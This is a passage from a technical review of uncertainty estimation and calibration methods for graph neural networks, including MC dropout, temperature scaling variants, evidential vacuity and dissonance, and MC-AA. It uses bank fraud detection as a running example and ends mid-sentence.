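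This conflicts with the widening spread that Gal and Ghahramani saw on the CO₂ data, and network size may be part of the reason. Djupskås and colleagues used two hidden layers of 32 units, or 124 in two dimensions, while Gal and Ghahramani used four or five layers of 1,024. *Deep Insights* recommends large networks for good uncertainty estimates, but GCNs on citation graphs tend to be small. Those of Hasanzadeh and colleagues had 128 units per layer, much closer in size to the networks that failed. Neither experiment used a graph, so the results may not carry over to GNNs, but the more recent ones, from Djupskås and colleagues, are a reason for caution about unfamiliar nodes when the network is small.

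Djupskås and colleagues fixed this by combining MC dropout networks trained from different random starting points. The networks made similar predictions where they had data and different ones in the gap, so the spread widened there as it should. This requires several training runs, and it implies that much of the useful disagreement came from retraining rather than dropout.

### The number of passes, and dropout added after training

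MC dropout requires $T$ forward passes instead of one. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 to draw smooth plots but considered 10 enough for a reasonable estimate, and they note that the passes can run in parallel. Graph experiments have used 20 (Hasanzadeh and colleagues), 100 (Munikoti and colleagues) and 128 (Huang and Chung). Each pass scores every node at once, so the extra computation is trivial on a graph the size of Cora, but a hundredfold increase is substantial for a bank that scores millions of accounts every morning.

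If dropout in a two-layer GCN acts only on the hidden units, the first layer gives the same output in every pass, so the bank has to compute it only once. However, this doesn't meet the condition that dropout should come before every layer of weights, and it also rules out edge dropout in the first layer.

The number of passes needed depends on the node. The error in an averaged probability is at most about $0.5/\sqrt T$, or 0.16 for 10 passes and 0.05 for 100. For a node like B, where the passes split evenly, 10 passes will almost always reveal the disagreement. Rare disagreement is harder to detect. If only one pass in 50 differs from the others, 20 passes will miss it about two times in three, and 128 passes will miss it about one time in 13. With few passes, many nodes will tie at nearly zero mutual information, and sampling noise will determine their ranking.

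Many networks in use were trained without dropout. Switching it on only at prediction time, called dropout injection, would make MC dropout a true post-hoc method. The Bayesian argument doesn't cover this case because it depends on the training loss, which makes the thinned networks fit the labels only if dropout is used during training. With dropout injection, the passes measure how much a trained network's predictions change when parts of it are randomly dropped. That might still correlate with error, but the correlation would need separate evidence.

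Munikoti and colleagues say their framework suits already trained networks, without retraining. But their experiments used a network trained with 10% dropout, and they cite Gal and Ghahramani for the rule that the dropout rate at prediction time should equal the training rate. For a network trained without dropout, that rule gives a rate of zero, so the predictions have no spread. The bank would have to choose a rate itself, using labelled accounts held out of training.

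The little direct evidence here is mildly favourable. In one comparison by Djupskås and colleagues, networks that used dropout only for prediction gave a spread closer in shape to that of the Bayesian methods than networks trained with dropout did. But the task was fitting a curve to 50 points. The comparison also combined several networks from different random starts, so disagreement between those networks may account for most of the result. A bank that tries injection can at least protect its accuracy by taking the label from the network with dropout switched off and using the random passes only for the uncertainty score.

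## Temperature scaling and its graph-aware versions

Temperature scaling needs one ordinary run of the trained network, with dropout off, and a modest number of labelled nodes. It divides all logits by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_{ic}(T)=\frac{e^{z_{ic}/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_{ik}/T}}$$

Suppose the bank uses three classes and an account has logits 3, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, which is the ordinary softmax, the network's confidence is 0.844. A temperature of 2 halves the logits to 1.5, 0.5 and 0 and lowers the confidence to 0.629, while a temperature of 0.5 raises it to 0.980. The largest logit stays the largest at every temperature, so the predicted class and the network's accuracy do not change.

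To choose $T$, the bank sets aside some labelled accounts that it did not train on, the calibration nodes. It freezes the network and picks the temperature with the lowest cross-entropy loss on them, also called the negative log-likelihood (NLL):

$$\hat T=\arg\min_{T>0}\;-\sum_{i\in\text{cal}}\ln p_{i,y_i}(T)$$

In a case with two classes, every calibration account has a gap of 3 between its logits, which gives a confidence of 95.3%. If only 80% of the predictions are right, the loss is lowest at $T=3/\ln 4\approx2.16$, which reduces the confidence to 80%. If 99% are right, the network is underconfident, and the best temperature is $3/\ln 99\approx0.65$.

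### Are GNNs overconfident or underconfident?

Guo and colleagues proposed temperature scaling in 2017 for image classifiers, which tend to be overconfident. *Are Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?* (Teixeira, Jalaian and Ribeiro, 2019) was the first paper to examine the calibration of GNNs. It tested GCNs and two other kinds of GNN, some with MC dropout, on citation graphs and the social network Friendster. On Citeseer, a GCN with MC dropout classified 74.9% of nodes correctly but had an ECE of 23.5%, so its confidence was still unreliable with dropout. Temperature scaling cut the ECE to 5.2%. On PubMed, it cut the ECE of the same kind of network from 4.1% to 1.1%.

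Temperature scaling failed on Friendster, where the best GCN reached only 35% accuracy on four classes. Its ECE after scaling was low (4.3%) only because most of its predictions were near-random guesses, which are well calibrated when their confidence is near 30%. Among predictions with more than 50% confidence, the calibration error was 17%. This error was larger for the graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Scaling lowered the GAT's overall ECE from 6.5% to 3.6%, but the calibration error of its confident predictions stayed at about 36%. The temperature was fitted mostly to the many nodes with near-random predictions, while the bank would care mostly about the others.

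In 2021 Wang, Liu, Shi and Yang reported that GNNs tend to be underconfident, unlike image classifiers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *On Calibration of Graph Neural Networks for Node Classification*, found the same for five types of GNN on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, using the training settings from the original papers. Their GCN classified 81.4% of Cora nodes correctly with an ECE of 23.5%, which implies an average confidence of about 58%. The most extreme case was SGC, a GCN without the non-linear steps. It classified 72.5% of Citeseer nodes correctly, but its average confidence was about 19%, close to the 16.7% for a random guess among six classes. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE from 53.6% to 4.5%.

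Whether a network is overconfident or underconfident also depends on how long it trains. Liu and colleagues trained a four-layer GCN on Cora without the usual early stopping, which ends training once the loss on held-out nodes stops improving. The network was underconfident after 100 passes over the data, well calibrated somewhere between 200 and 300, and overconfident after 400, with an ECE of 7.8%. Its accuracy had hardly changed since about pass 150. Slightly stronger weight decay prevented the drift. A bank that retrains its network therefore has to refit the temperature, even if accuracy looks the same.

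Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?*, looked for differences between nodes. They trained GCNs and GATs on seven graphs and identified five factors:

- GNNs are generally underconfident, although the GCN on one graph of co-authors, Physics, was already well calibrated.
- The entropy of the predictions varies more from node to node than it does for an image classifier.
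- Training nodes and their direct neighbours tend to be better calibrated than nodes further away.
- Nodes that are less confident than their neighbours tend to be worse calibrated.
- Nodes whose neighbours mostly get the same predicted label tend to be better calibrated.

The last three patterns are based on a rough measure. Hsu and colleagues assigned each node the calibration error of its confidence group, so nodes in the same group got the same error even if their neighbourhoods differed. The patterns may therefore partly reflect which nodes have high or low confidence.

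### A temperature for each node

A single temperature cannot correct overconfidence in some predictions and underconfidence in others. Suppose a model's predictions are right for 80% of one half of the bank's accounts and 99% of the other half, but all have a logit gap of 3. The best shared temperature, about 1.40, gives every prediction a confidence of 89.5%. The ECE is then zero because 89.5% of all predictions are right, although the confidence is 9.5 points too high for the first half and 9.5 points too low for the second. Temperatures of 2.16 and 0.65 would fix the two halves, but the logits cannot be used to tell which half an account belongs to, whereas its neighbours in the graph might be.

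CaGCN (Wang et al., 2021) attaches a second GCN to the frozen network and uses its output as each node's temperature. Seo, Seo and colleagues explain in *Towards Precise Prediction Uncertainty in GNNs* (2025) that confidence should rise where neighbours agree and stay the same or fall where they conflict. CaGCN's results were unstable in tests by Hsu and colleagues. It had the lowest ECE in two of 16 combinations of graph and network, but in seven it left the network worse calibrated than with no correction. They suspect that the second network is too complex for the task.

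Ratio-binned scaling, by Liu and colleagues, is much simpler. They noticed that GNNs were underconfident on nodes whose neighbours mostly share their label and overconfident on nodes whose neighbours mostly don't. Since the true labels are unknown, the method estimates the share from the network's own probabilities:

$$\hat r(i)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal N(i)|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal N(i)}p_{j,\hat y_i}$$

This is the average probability that node $i$'s neighbours $\mathcal N(i)$ have the label predicted for node $i$. The method sorts nodes into two to four groups by $\hat r$ and fits one temperature per group. It had a lower ECE than plain temperature scaling in 11 of 15 tests, mostly by small margins. A version that used the true labels of all nodes beat every practical method in 14 of the 15, but this overstates the benefit of the idea because the true ratio depends on the node's own true label. For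 example, if all of an account's partners are honest and its ratio is zero, the account must be fraudulent.

Graph attention temperature scaling (GATS), by Hsu and colleagues, builds all five factors into one formula:

$$T_i=T_0+\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\text{softplus}\Bigl(\omega\,\delta_i+\sum_{j\in\mathcal N(i)\cup\{i\}}\alpha_{ij}\,\gamma_j\,\tau_j^{h}\Bigr)$$

The constant $T_0$ corrects for general underconfidence. The term $\delta_i$ is the node's confidence minus the average confidence of its neighbours. Each $\tau_j^h$ is node $j$'s contribution, computed from its sorted logits, and the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is larger for neighbours with similar logits. The factor $\gamma_j$ has one fitted value for training nodes and another for their direct neighbours, and equals 1 elsewhere. Softplus is a smooth function with only positive outputs, and the method averages $H=8$ copies of the calculation.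 GATS had the lowest ECE in 14 of the 16 combinations, but often by a small margin. For the GCN on Cora, the ECE was 13.0% before correction, 3.9% with one shared temperature and 3.6% with GATS. The difference was larger on CoraFull, a larger citation graph, where the ECE was 5.5% with a shared temperature and 3.8% with GATS.

Seo and colleagues showed that neighbour agreement alone is not enough to choose a temperature. On CoraFull, nodes with the same share of agreeing neighbours could be underconfident at one level of confidence and overconfident at another. After calibration with CaGCN, nodes with over 90% confidence but only 10% to 20% agreeing neighbours were still underconfident by about 16 points. Their method, Simi-Mailbox, therefore groups nodes by both confidence and similarity to their neighbours, wherever they are in the graph, and fits one temperature per group. It adds to the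 usual loss the squared gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy on the calibration nodes. Simi-Mailbox had the lowest ECE in 15 of 16 combinations, with 1.97% for the GCN on Cora against 3.55% for GATS. Part of this lead is expected, because the method is trained to minimise almost the same quantity that ECE measures.

GETS, from 2025, combines several GNNs that each compute temperatures from different inputs. Unlike the other methods, it uses a separate factor for each class, so it can change the predicted label. Tae, Hwang and Lee (2026) found in *HoTS* that GETS changed at least one test prediction in 98.6% of their experiments. Users would therefore have to check a network's accuracy again after applying it.

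### HoTS: a temperature derived from homophily

These methods either learn or assume how the neighbourhood should affect the temperature. Tae and colleagues instead derived the relation for an idealised graph and used it to design homophily-aware temperature scaling (HoTS), published in September 2026.

In their idealised graph, there are $K$ equally common classes, and each node has $d$ neighbours, of which a share $h$ have its own label. A node's features are the mean of its class plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the class means are equally far apart. A one-layer linear GCN averages the features of a node and its neighbours. Let $m_c$ be the mean of class $c$ measured from the centre of all the means. The node itself adds $m_c$ to the sum, and its same-label neighbours add $dh\,m_c$. The other neighbours, spread evenly over the remaining classes, add $-d(1-h)\,m_c/(K-1)$,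 because the centred means sum to zero. Dividing by the $d+1$ nodes gives

$$\frac{1+d\tilde h}{d+1}\,m_c,\qquad \tilde h=\frac{Kh-1}{K-1}$$

plus noise of variance $\sigma^2/(d+1)$. The normalised homophily $\tilde h$ is 1 if all neighbours share the node's label and 0 if they share it only as often as chance would produce. If one scores each class by how well the average matches its mean, the exact probabilities are a softmax of those scores with temperature

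$$T=\frac{\sigma^2}{\rho_0\,(1+d\tilde h)}$$

where $\rho_0$ is the length of $m_c$. The more the neighbours agree with the node, the stronger the signal and the lower the right temperature.

For a bank with two classes and an account with four partners, the bracket is 5 if all four partners share the account's label, 3 if three do and 1 if two do. An account that shares its label with two partners therefore needs five times the temperature of one that shares it with all four. If only one partner shares the label, the bracket is −1, so the scores favour the wrong class and no positive temperature can correct the prediction.

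On a real graph, HoTS uses the formula

$$T_i=T_{\text{base}}+\frac{\beta\sqrt{2K\ln K\,(1-e_i)}}{(|\hat h_i|+0.02)^{\alpha}}$$

Here $e_i$ is the entropy of the prediction divided by its maximum, so the numerator is larger for more confident predictions. A small additional GCN, trained on labelled nodes that have some labelled neighbours, produces the estimate $\hat h_i$ of normalised homophily. The three fitted parameters are the base temperature $T_{\text{base}}$, the size of the correction $\beta$ and the exponent $\alpha$. In the idealised graph with strong homophily, $\alpha$ would be 1, but errors in the homophily estimate weaken the relation. On synthetic graphs, the fitted exponent fell from 1.009 with exact homophily to 0.182 with the noisiest estimates.

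The absolute value in the denominator keeps the temperature positive, but this causes a problem when there are two classes. An account whose partners all have the opposite label has $\tilde h=-1$. If $\tilde h$ is estimated accurately, HoTS would give this account the same temperature as an equally confident account whose partners all share its label, even though, according to the derivation, the first account's scores favor the wrong class. Tae and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is not exact in this region.

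HoTS was tested on 18 graphs with GCNs and GATs, ten runs each, using 20% of nodes for training and 10% for calibration. The mean ECE was 11.43% without correction, 6.04% with temperature scaling and 4.79% with HoTS, the lowest of the nine methods. Almost three quarters of the improvement over temperature scaling came from three tiny graphs of university web pages, Texas, Cornell and Wisconsin, with 183 to 251 nodes each. On the eight graphs classed as homophilic, HoTS lowered the mean ECE only from about 2.1% to 1.9%, and on Citeseer and PubMed it did slightly worse than temperature scaling.

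The homophily term also contributed little. A version that used only the entropy and ignored the neighbours had a mean ECE of 4.83%, against 4.79% for the full method. Fixing the exponent at its theoretical value of 1 gave 5.90%, almost as bad as plain temperature scaling. The derivation may well be right for the graph it describes, but estimates of homophily on real graphs seem too noisy for the term to help much. Among nodes of similar confidence and degree, true homophily correlated with correctness at 0.38 with all graphs pooled. But, as with ratio-binned scaling, computing it requires the node's own true label, which also determines whether the prediction is correct, so part of the correlation comes from how the two are defined.

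### Structural temperature scaling

Huang (2026), in *Interpretable structural temperature scaling for calibrating graph neural networks and point-cloud segmentation*, published in November, dispenses with both theory and additional networks. The method, ISTS, computes eleven descriptors of each node and combines them linearly:

$$T_i=\text{softplus}(b+w^{\top}\phi_i)+0.05$$

The descriptors $\phi_i$ cover the node's confidence and entropy, its number of links, and its agreement with its neighbours. They also include its distance to the nearest training node and the result of spreading the training labels along the links without a GNN. The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ make twelve parameters in total. A penalty pulls $w$ towards zero, where the method becomes plain temperature scaling, and cross-validation on the calibration nodes sets the penalty's strength. In 114 of 210 runs, cross-validation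 selected the strongest penalty available, which made the temperatures nearly constant. In those runs, the calibration nodes provided no good evidence for giving nodes different temperatures.

On seven graphs with two types of network, ISTS lowered the NLL by 1.8% compared with temperature scaling and had the best average rank of twelve methods. Using only the node's own confidence and entropy lowered it by 0.6%, so the graph information helped here. Huang then fixed the method and the analysis in advance and tested ISTS on three new graphs. It again had the best rank on NLL and beat temperature scaling in all six settings, but its average rank on ECE was 8.17 of 13, behind temperature scaling at 7.00.

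The methods also rank differently across studies. The table compares their average ranks by ECE in Tae and colleagues' 18-graph test and Huang's original seven-graph test. WATS is based on graph wavelets, and HTS sets the temperature from the entropy alone.

| Method | Fitted parameters on Cora | Mean ECE, 18 graphs | Rank among 9, 18 graphs | Rank among 12, 7 graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 6.04% | 5.61 | 8.14 |
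| HTS | 2 | 5.37% | 3.94 | 4.64 |
| Ratio-binned scaling | 2–4 | – | – | 7.71 |
| CaGCN | 145 | 5.43% | 4.08 | 9.50 |
| GATS | 60 | 5.79% | 4.38 | 3.21 |
| GETS | about 140,000 | 6.32% | 7.22 | 10.14 |
| WATS | 113 | 7.11% | 6.42 | 4.79 |
| HoTS | about 46,000, mostly in its homophily estimator | 4.79% | 3.33 | 6.64 |
| ISTS | 12 | – | – | 3.64 |

HoTS ranks first in its own authors' test and in the middle of the other, where GATS ranks higher than in the first test and CaGCN ranks lower. Neither test includes Simi-Mailbox. The tests used different graphs, and Huang calibrated on 5% of nodes instead of 10%, which should hurt methods with many parameters. Implementation also matters, since WATS did better with a different rule for stopping training. GETS did poorly in both tests, while HTS, which has only two parameters, did fairly well in both.

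Huang reduced the calibration sets of the citation graphs and found that no node-wise method tested improved on temperature scaling when the set had fewer than about 100 nodes. At a tenth of the original size, ISTS had an NLL of 0.827, against 0.643 for a single temperature. A bank with a few hundred labelled accounts needs most of them for training, so a single temperature is probably the right choice.

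### Better calibration, nearly the same flags

Tae and colleagues also ran a test closer to the bank's problem. They ranked the nodes by corrected confidence, rejected the least confident and measured the accuracy of the rest, averaged over the 18 graphs:

| Share of nodes kept | No correction | Temperature scaling | HoTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67.39% | 67.39% | 67.39% |
| 90% | 70.01% | 70.08% | 70.15% |
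| 80% | 71.94% | 72.05% | 72.11% |
| 70% | 73.60% | 73.73% | 73.81% |

HoTS cut the calibration error by more than half but hardly changed the errors among the predictions the network kept. For 10,000 nodes at 70% coverage, these averages correspond to 1,848 errors among the 7,000 predictions without correction, 1,839 with temperature scaling and 1,833 with HoTS. HoTS has the best figure at most coverage levels, but avoiding 15 errors in 7,000 predictions would rarely justify a new method for a bank.

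With two classes and one shared temperature, scaling cannot change the ranking of nodes by confidence. If the gap between the two logits is $g$, the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-g/T})$, which increases with $g$ at every temperature $T$. The AUROC is therefore the same before and after scaling, and if the bank flags the 1,350 accounts with the least confident predictions, it flags the same accounts either way. Calibration would help the bank set a meaningful threshold, such as "review everything below 90%", and estimate how many errors to expect above it.

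With three or more classes, one shared temperature can change the order. Take two nodes:

| Logits | Confidence at $T=1$ | Confidence at $T=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, −10 | 0.881 | 0.982 |
| 2.6, 0, 0 | 0.871 | 0.989 |

The node in the upper row has one serious rival class, with a logit 2 below the top. The other node has two rivals, both 2.6 below. At a temperature of 1, the two more distant rivals have slightly more combined probability than the single closer one. Lowering the temperature reduces the probability of more distant rivals faster, so the nodes' order by confidence reverses. The new order is not necessarily better for finding errors, because the temperature is chosen to minimise the loss over all calibration nodes, not the number of errors ranked too low.

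Node-wise temperatures can reorder nodes much more, even with two classes. In the example with 80% and 99% accurate halves, all accounts had the same confidence, so the AUROC for detecting errors was 0.5. Separate temperatures that match each half's confidence to its true accuracy raise the AUROC to about 0.75. If the method swapped the two temperatures, the AUROC would fall to about 0.25, and investigators would mostly review accounts from the more accurate half. An attacker who can alter a node's neighbourhood may also be able to influence its temperature.

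Huang evaluated both calibration and ranking on a different task, in which a network labels the points of 3D shapes as parts of objects. Huang measured ranking by the area under the curve of error rate against coverage, so lower is better. Without correction, the ECE was 0.64% and the area 0.773%. Of the three methods compared here, temperature scaling had the lowest ECE, 0.26%, but left the area unchanged. ISTS had the best ranking, with an area of 0.769%, but a slightly higher ECE of 0.32%, so choosing by ECE alone would not select it. Vector scaling, which rescales and shifts each class's logit separately, lowered the ECE to 0.45% but raised the area to 0.885%. It can also change predictions, so some of that increase may come from lower accuracy.

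Other post-hoc scores, such as the energy scores researchers use to find unfamiliar nodes, are not designed to match confidence to accuracy.

### What a low ECE can hide

Average calibration over a graph can improve while calibration for an important group of nodes gets worse. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhance GNNs with Reliable Confidence Estimation via Adversarial Calibration Learning*, found this for a GCN on PubMed. The GCN was underconfident overall, so every calibration method they plotted raised its confidence. But among the quarter of nodes with the most links, its highly confident predictions were already overconfident, and calibration made them more so. In a payment network, these nodes could be the accounts with the most partners, where a wrong label may do the most damage.

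ECE also depends on how one groups the predictions. Suppose half of the nodes have 92% confidence and 98% accuracy, and the other half have 98% confidence and 92% accuracy. With ten equal-width confidence bins, all the nodes fall in the same bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the ECE is zero. With twenty bins, the halves separate and the ECE is 6%. The zero is especially misleading because the more confident predictions are wrong more often, so confidence has an AUROC of only about 0.34 for detecting errors.

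On small graphs, chance alone produces a sizeable ECE. The Texas graph has about 128 test nodes, or about 13 per group when they are spread evenly over ten groups. At that size, even a perfectly calibrated network would have an ECE of roughly 9%. HoTS had an ECE of 15.4% on Texas and temperature scaling 21.6%, so some of each figure is probably noise. The mean ECE depends heavily on three tiny graphs, so this noise is another reason to treat it with caution.

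The labeled nodes used for calibration also have to resemble the nodes that the network classifies later. In the Friendster experiments, Teixeira and colleagues weighted the training loss so that all four classes counted equally, although one class contained 60% of the nodes. The scaled GCN's ECE of 4.3% came from a test with the same weighting, and it was 11.0% with the real mix of classes. A bank could easily calibrate on the wrong mix, because investigators tend to label suspicious accounts, where fraud is much more common than among all accounts.

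Distance from the labelled nodes has a similar effect. On two graphs of Amazon products, Huang found that nodes at least three links from any training node were still 16 to 27 points overconfident after temperature scaling. ISTS, which uses that distance, reduced the overconfidence to between 8 and 18 points. It could learn the correction because its calibration set included such nodes, but it could not do so for the accounts in the bank's new country, which have no labels.

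If the network is underconfident on old accounts, temperature scaling can worsen its calibration on new ones. With the logit gap of 3 from before and 99% accuracy on the old accounts, the fitted temperature of 0.65 raises confidence from 95.3% to 99%. If accounts from the new country have the same gap but only 80% accuracy, the correction increases their overconfidence from 15 to 19 percentage points.

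## Does high uncertainty mark wrong predictions? Experiments on unaltered graphs

The simplest test of an uncertainty score uses a clean graph, with no attacker and no unfamiliar nodes. Researchers train a GNN on the graph, compute the score for test nodes whose labels they withheld from training, and use the AUROC to measure how well the score separates misclassified nodes from correctly classified ones. The bank could do the same with labelled accounts that it kept out of training. One ordinary run of the network already provides an uncertainty score, the entropy of the softmax output, so MC dropout has to identify errors better than this entropy does to justify its extra passes.

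### Vacuity and dissonance

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data*, compared five kinds of uncertainty on six graphs. Three are the entropy, aleatoric and epistemic scores that MC dropout provides. The other two, vacuity and dissonance, come from subjective logic, a theory of reasoning with incomplete or conflicting evidence. To obtain them, Zhao and colleagues replaced the softmax of a GCN with a ReLU, so that the network outputs an amount of evidence $e_k\ge 0$ for each of the $K$ classes. With $S=K+\sum_k e_k$, each class has a belief $b_k=e_k/S$ and a probability $(e_k+1)/S$, and the two scores are

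$$\text{vacuity}=\frac{K}{S},\qquad \text{dissonance}=\sum_{i}b_i\,\frac{\sum_{j\ne i}b_j\,\text{Bal}(b_j,b_i)}{\sum_{j\ne i}b_j},\qquad \text{Bal}(b_j,b_i)=1-\frac{|b_j-b_i|}{b_j+b_i}$$

Vacuity measures lack of evidence. It is 1 when the network has no evidence and shrinks as evidence for any class accumulates. Dissonance measures conflict and is high when several classes have large, similar beliefs.

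Suppose the bank's network finds the following evidence about three accounts:

| Evidence (honest, fraudulent) | Probability of "honest" | Entropy | Vacuity | Dissonance | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18, 0 | 0.95 | 0.199 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.021 |
| 9, 9 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.024 |
| 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 1 | 0 | 0.193 |

Entropy cannot distinguish the account with conflicting evidence from the one with no evidence, but vacuity and dissonance separate them clearly. Zhao and colleagues prove this for any number of classes. They also say that mutual information can't separate the two cases because it is low in both. In the table, however, it is eight times higher for the account with no evidence, which is enough to rank the two accounts. The table's values follow exactly from the distribution over class probabilities that the evidence defines, whereas the experiments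 computed mutual information from dropout passes, which may not behave the same way.

With two classes, dissonance simplifies to $2(1-\text{confidence})-\text{vacuity}$, which measures low confidence after subtracting the part due to missing evidence. This makes it suitable for detecting errors on accounts for which the network has evidence. An account with no evidence, however, gets a dissonance of zero, even though its predicted label is no better than a random guess.

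### Which scores find the errors

Zhao and colleagues trained on 20 labelled nodes per class and tested on 1,000 nodes. Besides the three citation graphs, they used two graphs of Amazon products that people often buy together and a graph of physicists who have written papers together. MC dropout ran 100 passes with a drop rate of 0.5. The first three columns of scores below come from standard GCNs, and the last two from the full evidence-based network:

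| Graph | Plain softmax entropy | MC dropout entropy | MC dropout mutual information | Vacuity | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.796 | 0.769 | 0.667 | 0.706 | 0.824 |
| Citeseer | 0.714 | 0.698 | 0.608 | 0.654 | 0.740 |
| PubMed | 0.685 | 0.672 | 0.661 | 0.641 | 0.733 |
| Amazon Photo | 0.868 | 0.846 | 0.844 | 0.660 | 0.893 |
| Amazon Computer | 0.817 | 0.792 | 0.759 | 0.650 | 0.878 |
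| Coauthor Physics | 0.887 | 0.877 | 0.841 | 0.802 | 0.914 |

Dissonance was the best score on every graph. Among the scores from their own network, Zhao and colleagues ranked entropy and aleatoric uncertainty next, and vacuity and the dropout-based epistemic score last. But the lowest ranks vary by graph. On the two Amazon graphs, their network's epistemic score reached 0.834 and 0.796, far above vacuity, and on Amazon Photo it matched entropy.

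MC dropout detected wrong predictions less well than a plain GCN run once. On all six graphs, the plain GCN's AUROC was one to almost three points higher than that of the entropy of 100 averaged dropout passes. Mutual information did worse still. Combining ordinary dropout with edge dropout didn't help. Its mutual information had an AUROC of 0.561 on Cora and 0.512 on Citeseer, barely above chance, and its entropy (0.766 and 0.711) stayed just below the plain network's. One possible reason is that the network is small. The standard GCN for citation graphs has only 16 hidden units, so each pass at a drop rate of 0.5 uses about eight of them. But dropout also did worse than the plain GCN on the larger graphs, so this can't be the whole explanation.

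Dissonance doesn't need the extra passes either. An evidence-based GCN without dropout had a dissonance AUROC of 0.815 on Cora and beat plain softmax entropy on all six graphs, though only by half a point on PubMed and less than a point on Coauthor Physics. But the bank would have to train its network with a different loss, so dissonance is not a post-hoc method. The size of the full method's gain on PubMed is also unclear, because Zhao and colleagues give its dissonance AUROC there as 0.733 in their main results and 0.699 in a later comparison of variants, with the same accuracy. The lower figure would reduce its lead over plain softmax from almost five points to little more than one.

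The experiments also omit an obvious baseline, the margin between the two highest softmax probabilities. Dissonance is high when the leading classes are close together, and the margin measures something similar on any softmax output. The results therefore don't show how much of dissonance's advantage comes from modelling evidence and how much from comparing the leading classes.

### Classes left out of training

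In a second test, Zhao and colleagues removed between one and four classes from the training labels and measured how well each score identified nodes of the missing classes. The network mislabels every such node, so this test also concerns errors, but ones that arise from a lack of knowledge. Vacuity did best this time, and dissonance, which does not measure missing evidence, fell as low as 0.552 on Citeseer.

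The full network reached these results with help from the graph. During training it pulled each node's evidence towards an estimate based on distance to the labelled nodes. Each labelled node contributes

$$g(d)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-d^2/2}$$

to the evidence for its own class, where $d$ is the number of links on the shortest path to it. A labelled account one link away adds 0.24, one at two links 0.054, and one at three links 0.004. The table shows how much this term matters:

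| Graph | Plain softmax entropy | MC dropout entropy | MC dropout mutual information | Vacuity, no distance term | Vacuity, with distance term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.807 | 0.809 | 0.705 | 0.845 | 0.876 |
| Citeseer | 0.708 | 0.706 | 0.614 | 0.786 | 0.848 |
| PubMed | 0.683 | 0.667 | 0.608 | 0.718 | 0.746 |
| Amazon Photo | 0.844 | 0.843 | 0.587 | 0.640 | 0.934 |
| Amazon Computer | 0.740 | 0.743 | 0.705 | 0.537 | 0.823 |
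| Coauthor Physics | 0.891 | 0.893 | 0.784 | 0.887 | 0.913 |

Without the distance term, vacuity did worse than softmax entropy on three of the six graphs and was close to chance on Amazon Computer. Much of its success on the Amazon graphs therefore comes from distance to labelled nodes. In a homophilous graph, nodes of a missing class link mostly to each other and have few labelled nodes nearby, so the distance term has an advantage in this test. The term would probably help with accounts in the bank's new country that trade among themselves, but less with a new account whose first payment goes to an old, labelled customer.

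The best results for detecting errors and for detecting missing classes also come from different training runs. The weight on the distance term was 0.001 for errors and 0.1 for missing classes. A bank that wants the best scores on both tasks might need two networks.

### Why the spread between passes fails

For missing classes, the full network's epistemic uncertainty was the worst of its five scores on every graph, with an AUROC of 0.322 on Amazon Photo, well below chance. Zhao and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that vacuity is always larger than epistemic uncertainty, so the epistemic score might capture less. This doesn't explain much, since dividing every node's score by ten would leave the AUROC unchanged.

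Their other reason is semi-supervised training: the network has already used the unlabelled test nodes, which could make its predictions for them stable, so that different dropout masks give nearly the same answer. To test this, they turned to images. They trained classifiers on 50 labelled handwritten digits and measured the average mutual information of MC dropout on 49,950 other images, half of them digits and half pictures of clothing. One classifier saw only the labelled digits. Three others also trained on the unlabelled images, clothing included, with standard semi-supervised methods:

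| Training | Digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled digits only | 0.140 | 0.249 |
| Virtual adversarial training | 0.116 | 0.049 |
| Mean Teacher | 0.105 | 0.076 |
| Pseudo-labels | 0.041 | 0.020 |

With ordinary training, the unfamiliar images had the higher epistemic uncertainty. After semi-supervised training, they had the lower one with all three methods.

The reversal is striking, but it is weaker evidence about graphs than about images. All three semi-supervised methods explicitly train the classifier to give stable or confident predictions on unlabelled images. The training loss of a GCN covers only labelled nodes and has no such term. The experiment also tested unfamiliar inputs, so it gives no direct evidence about ordinary errors among digits. If the explanation is right, epistemic scores should work better for accounts that join the graph after training, because the network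 has not seen them. The bank would have to test this on its own new accounts, since the benchmark used here is transductive.

### Changing the input instead of the network

Ismail Alarab and Simant Prakoonwit have a different explanation for dropout's failures. In their account, dropout shifts the boundary between classes slightly from pass to pass, so it can only flag nodes close to that boundary. A fraudulent account that lies well inside the honest region stays on the wrong side in every pass. Alarab and Prakoonwit (2021), in *Adversarial Attack for Uncertainty Estimation*, therefore proposed moving the node rather than the boundary. Their method, Monte Carlo adversarial attack (MC-AA), works as follows:

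1. Assume a class for the node and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the node's features, which gives the direction that changes the prediction fastest.
2. Shift every feature by a small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign, using 10 or 20 values of $\epsilon$ between $-\epsilon_{\max}$ and $\epsilon_{\max}$.
3. Compute the mutual information between the resulting predictions, as with dropout passes.

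Despite the name, there is no attacker here. The bank itself would make the changes to see how easily a prediction flips.

The argument about overlapping classes treats two different situations as one. In one, honest and fraudulent accounts share the same features, and every pass gives a probability near 50%, as for node A in the earlier four-pass example. MC dropout detects this kind of overlap if the user measures entropy rather than mutual information. This is consistent with the results of Zhao and colleagues, in which predictive entropy and expected entropy, computed from the same dropout passes, both found errors better than mutual information on all six graphs. Alarab and Prakoonwit scored dropout only by mutual information, which is designed to exclude overlap.

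The other situation is that of node C, the fraudulent account with a 97% probability of being honest in every pass, and there the objection holds. But MC-AA may not do much better. Suppose there are two classes, the network gives node $i$ a probability $p_i$ for one of them, and $s_i$ is how fast the gap between its logits changes with $\epsilon$. For small changes, the MC-AA score is approximately

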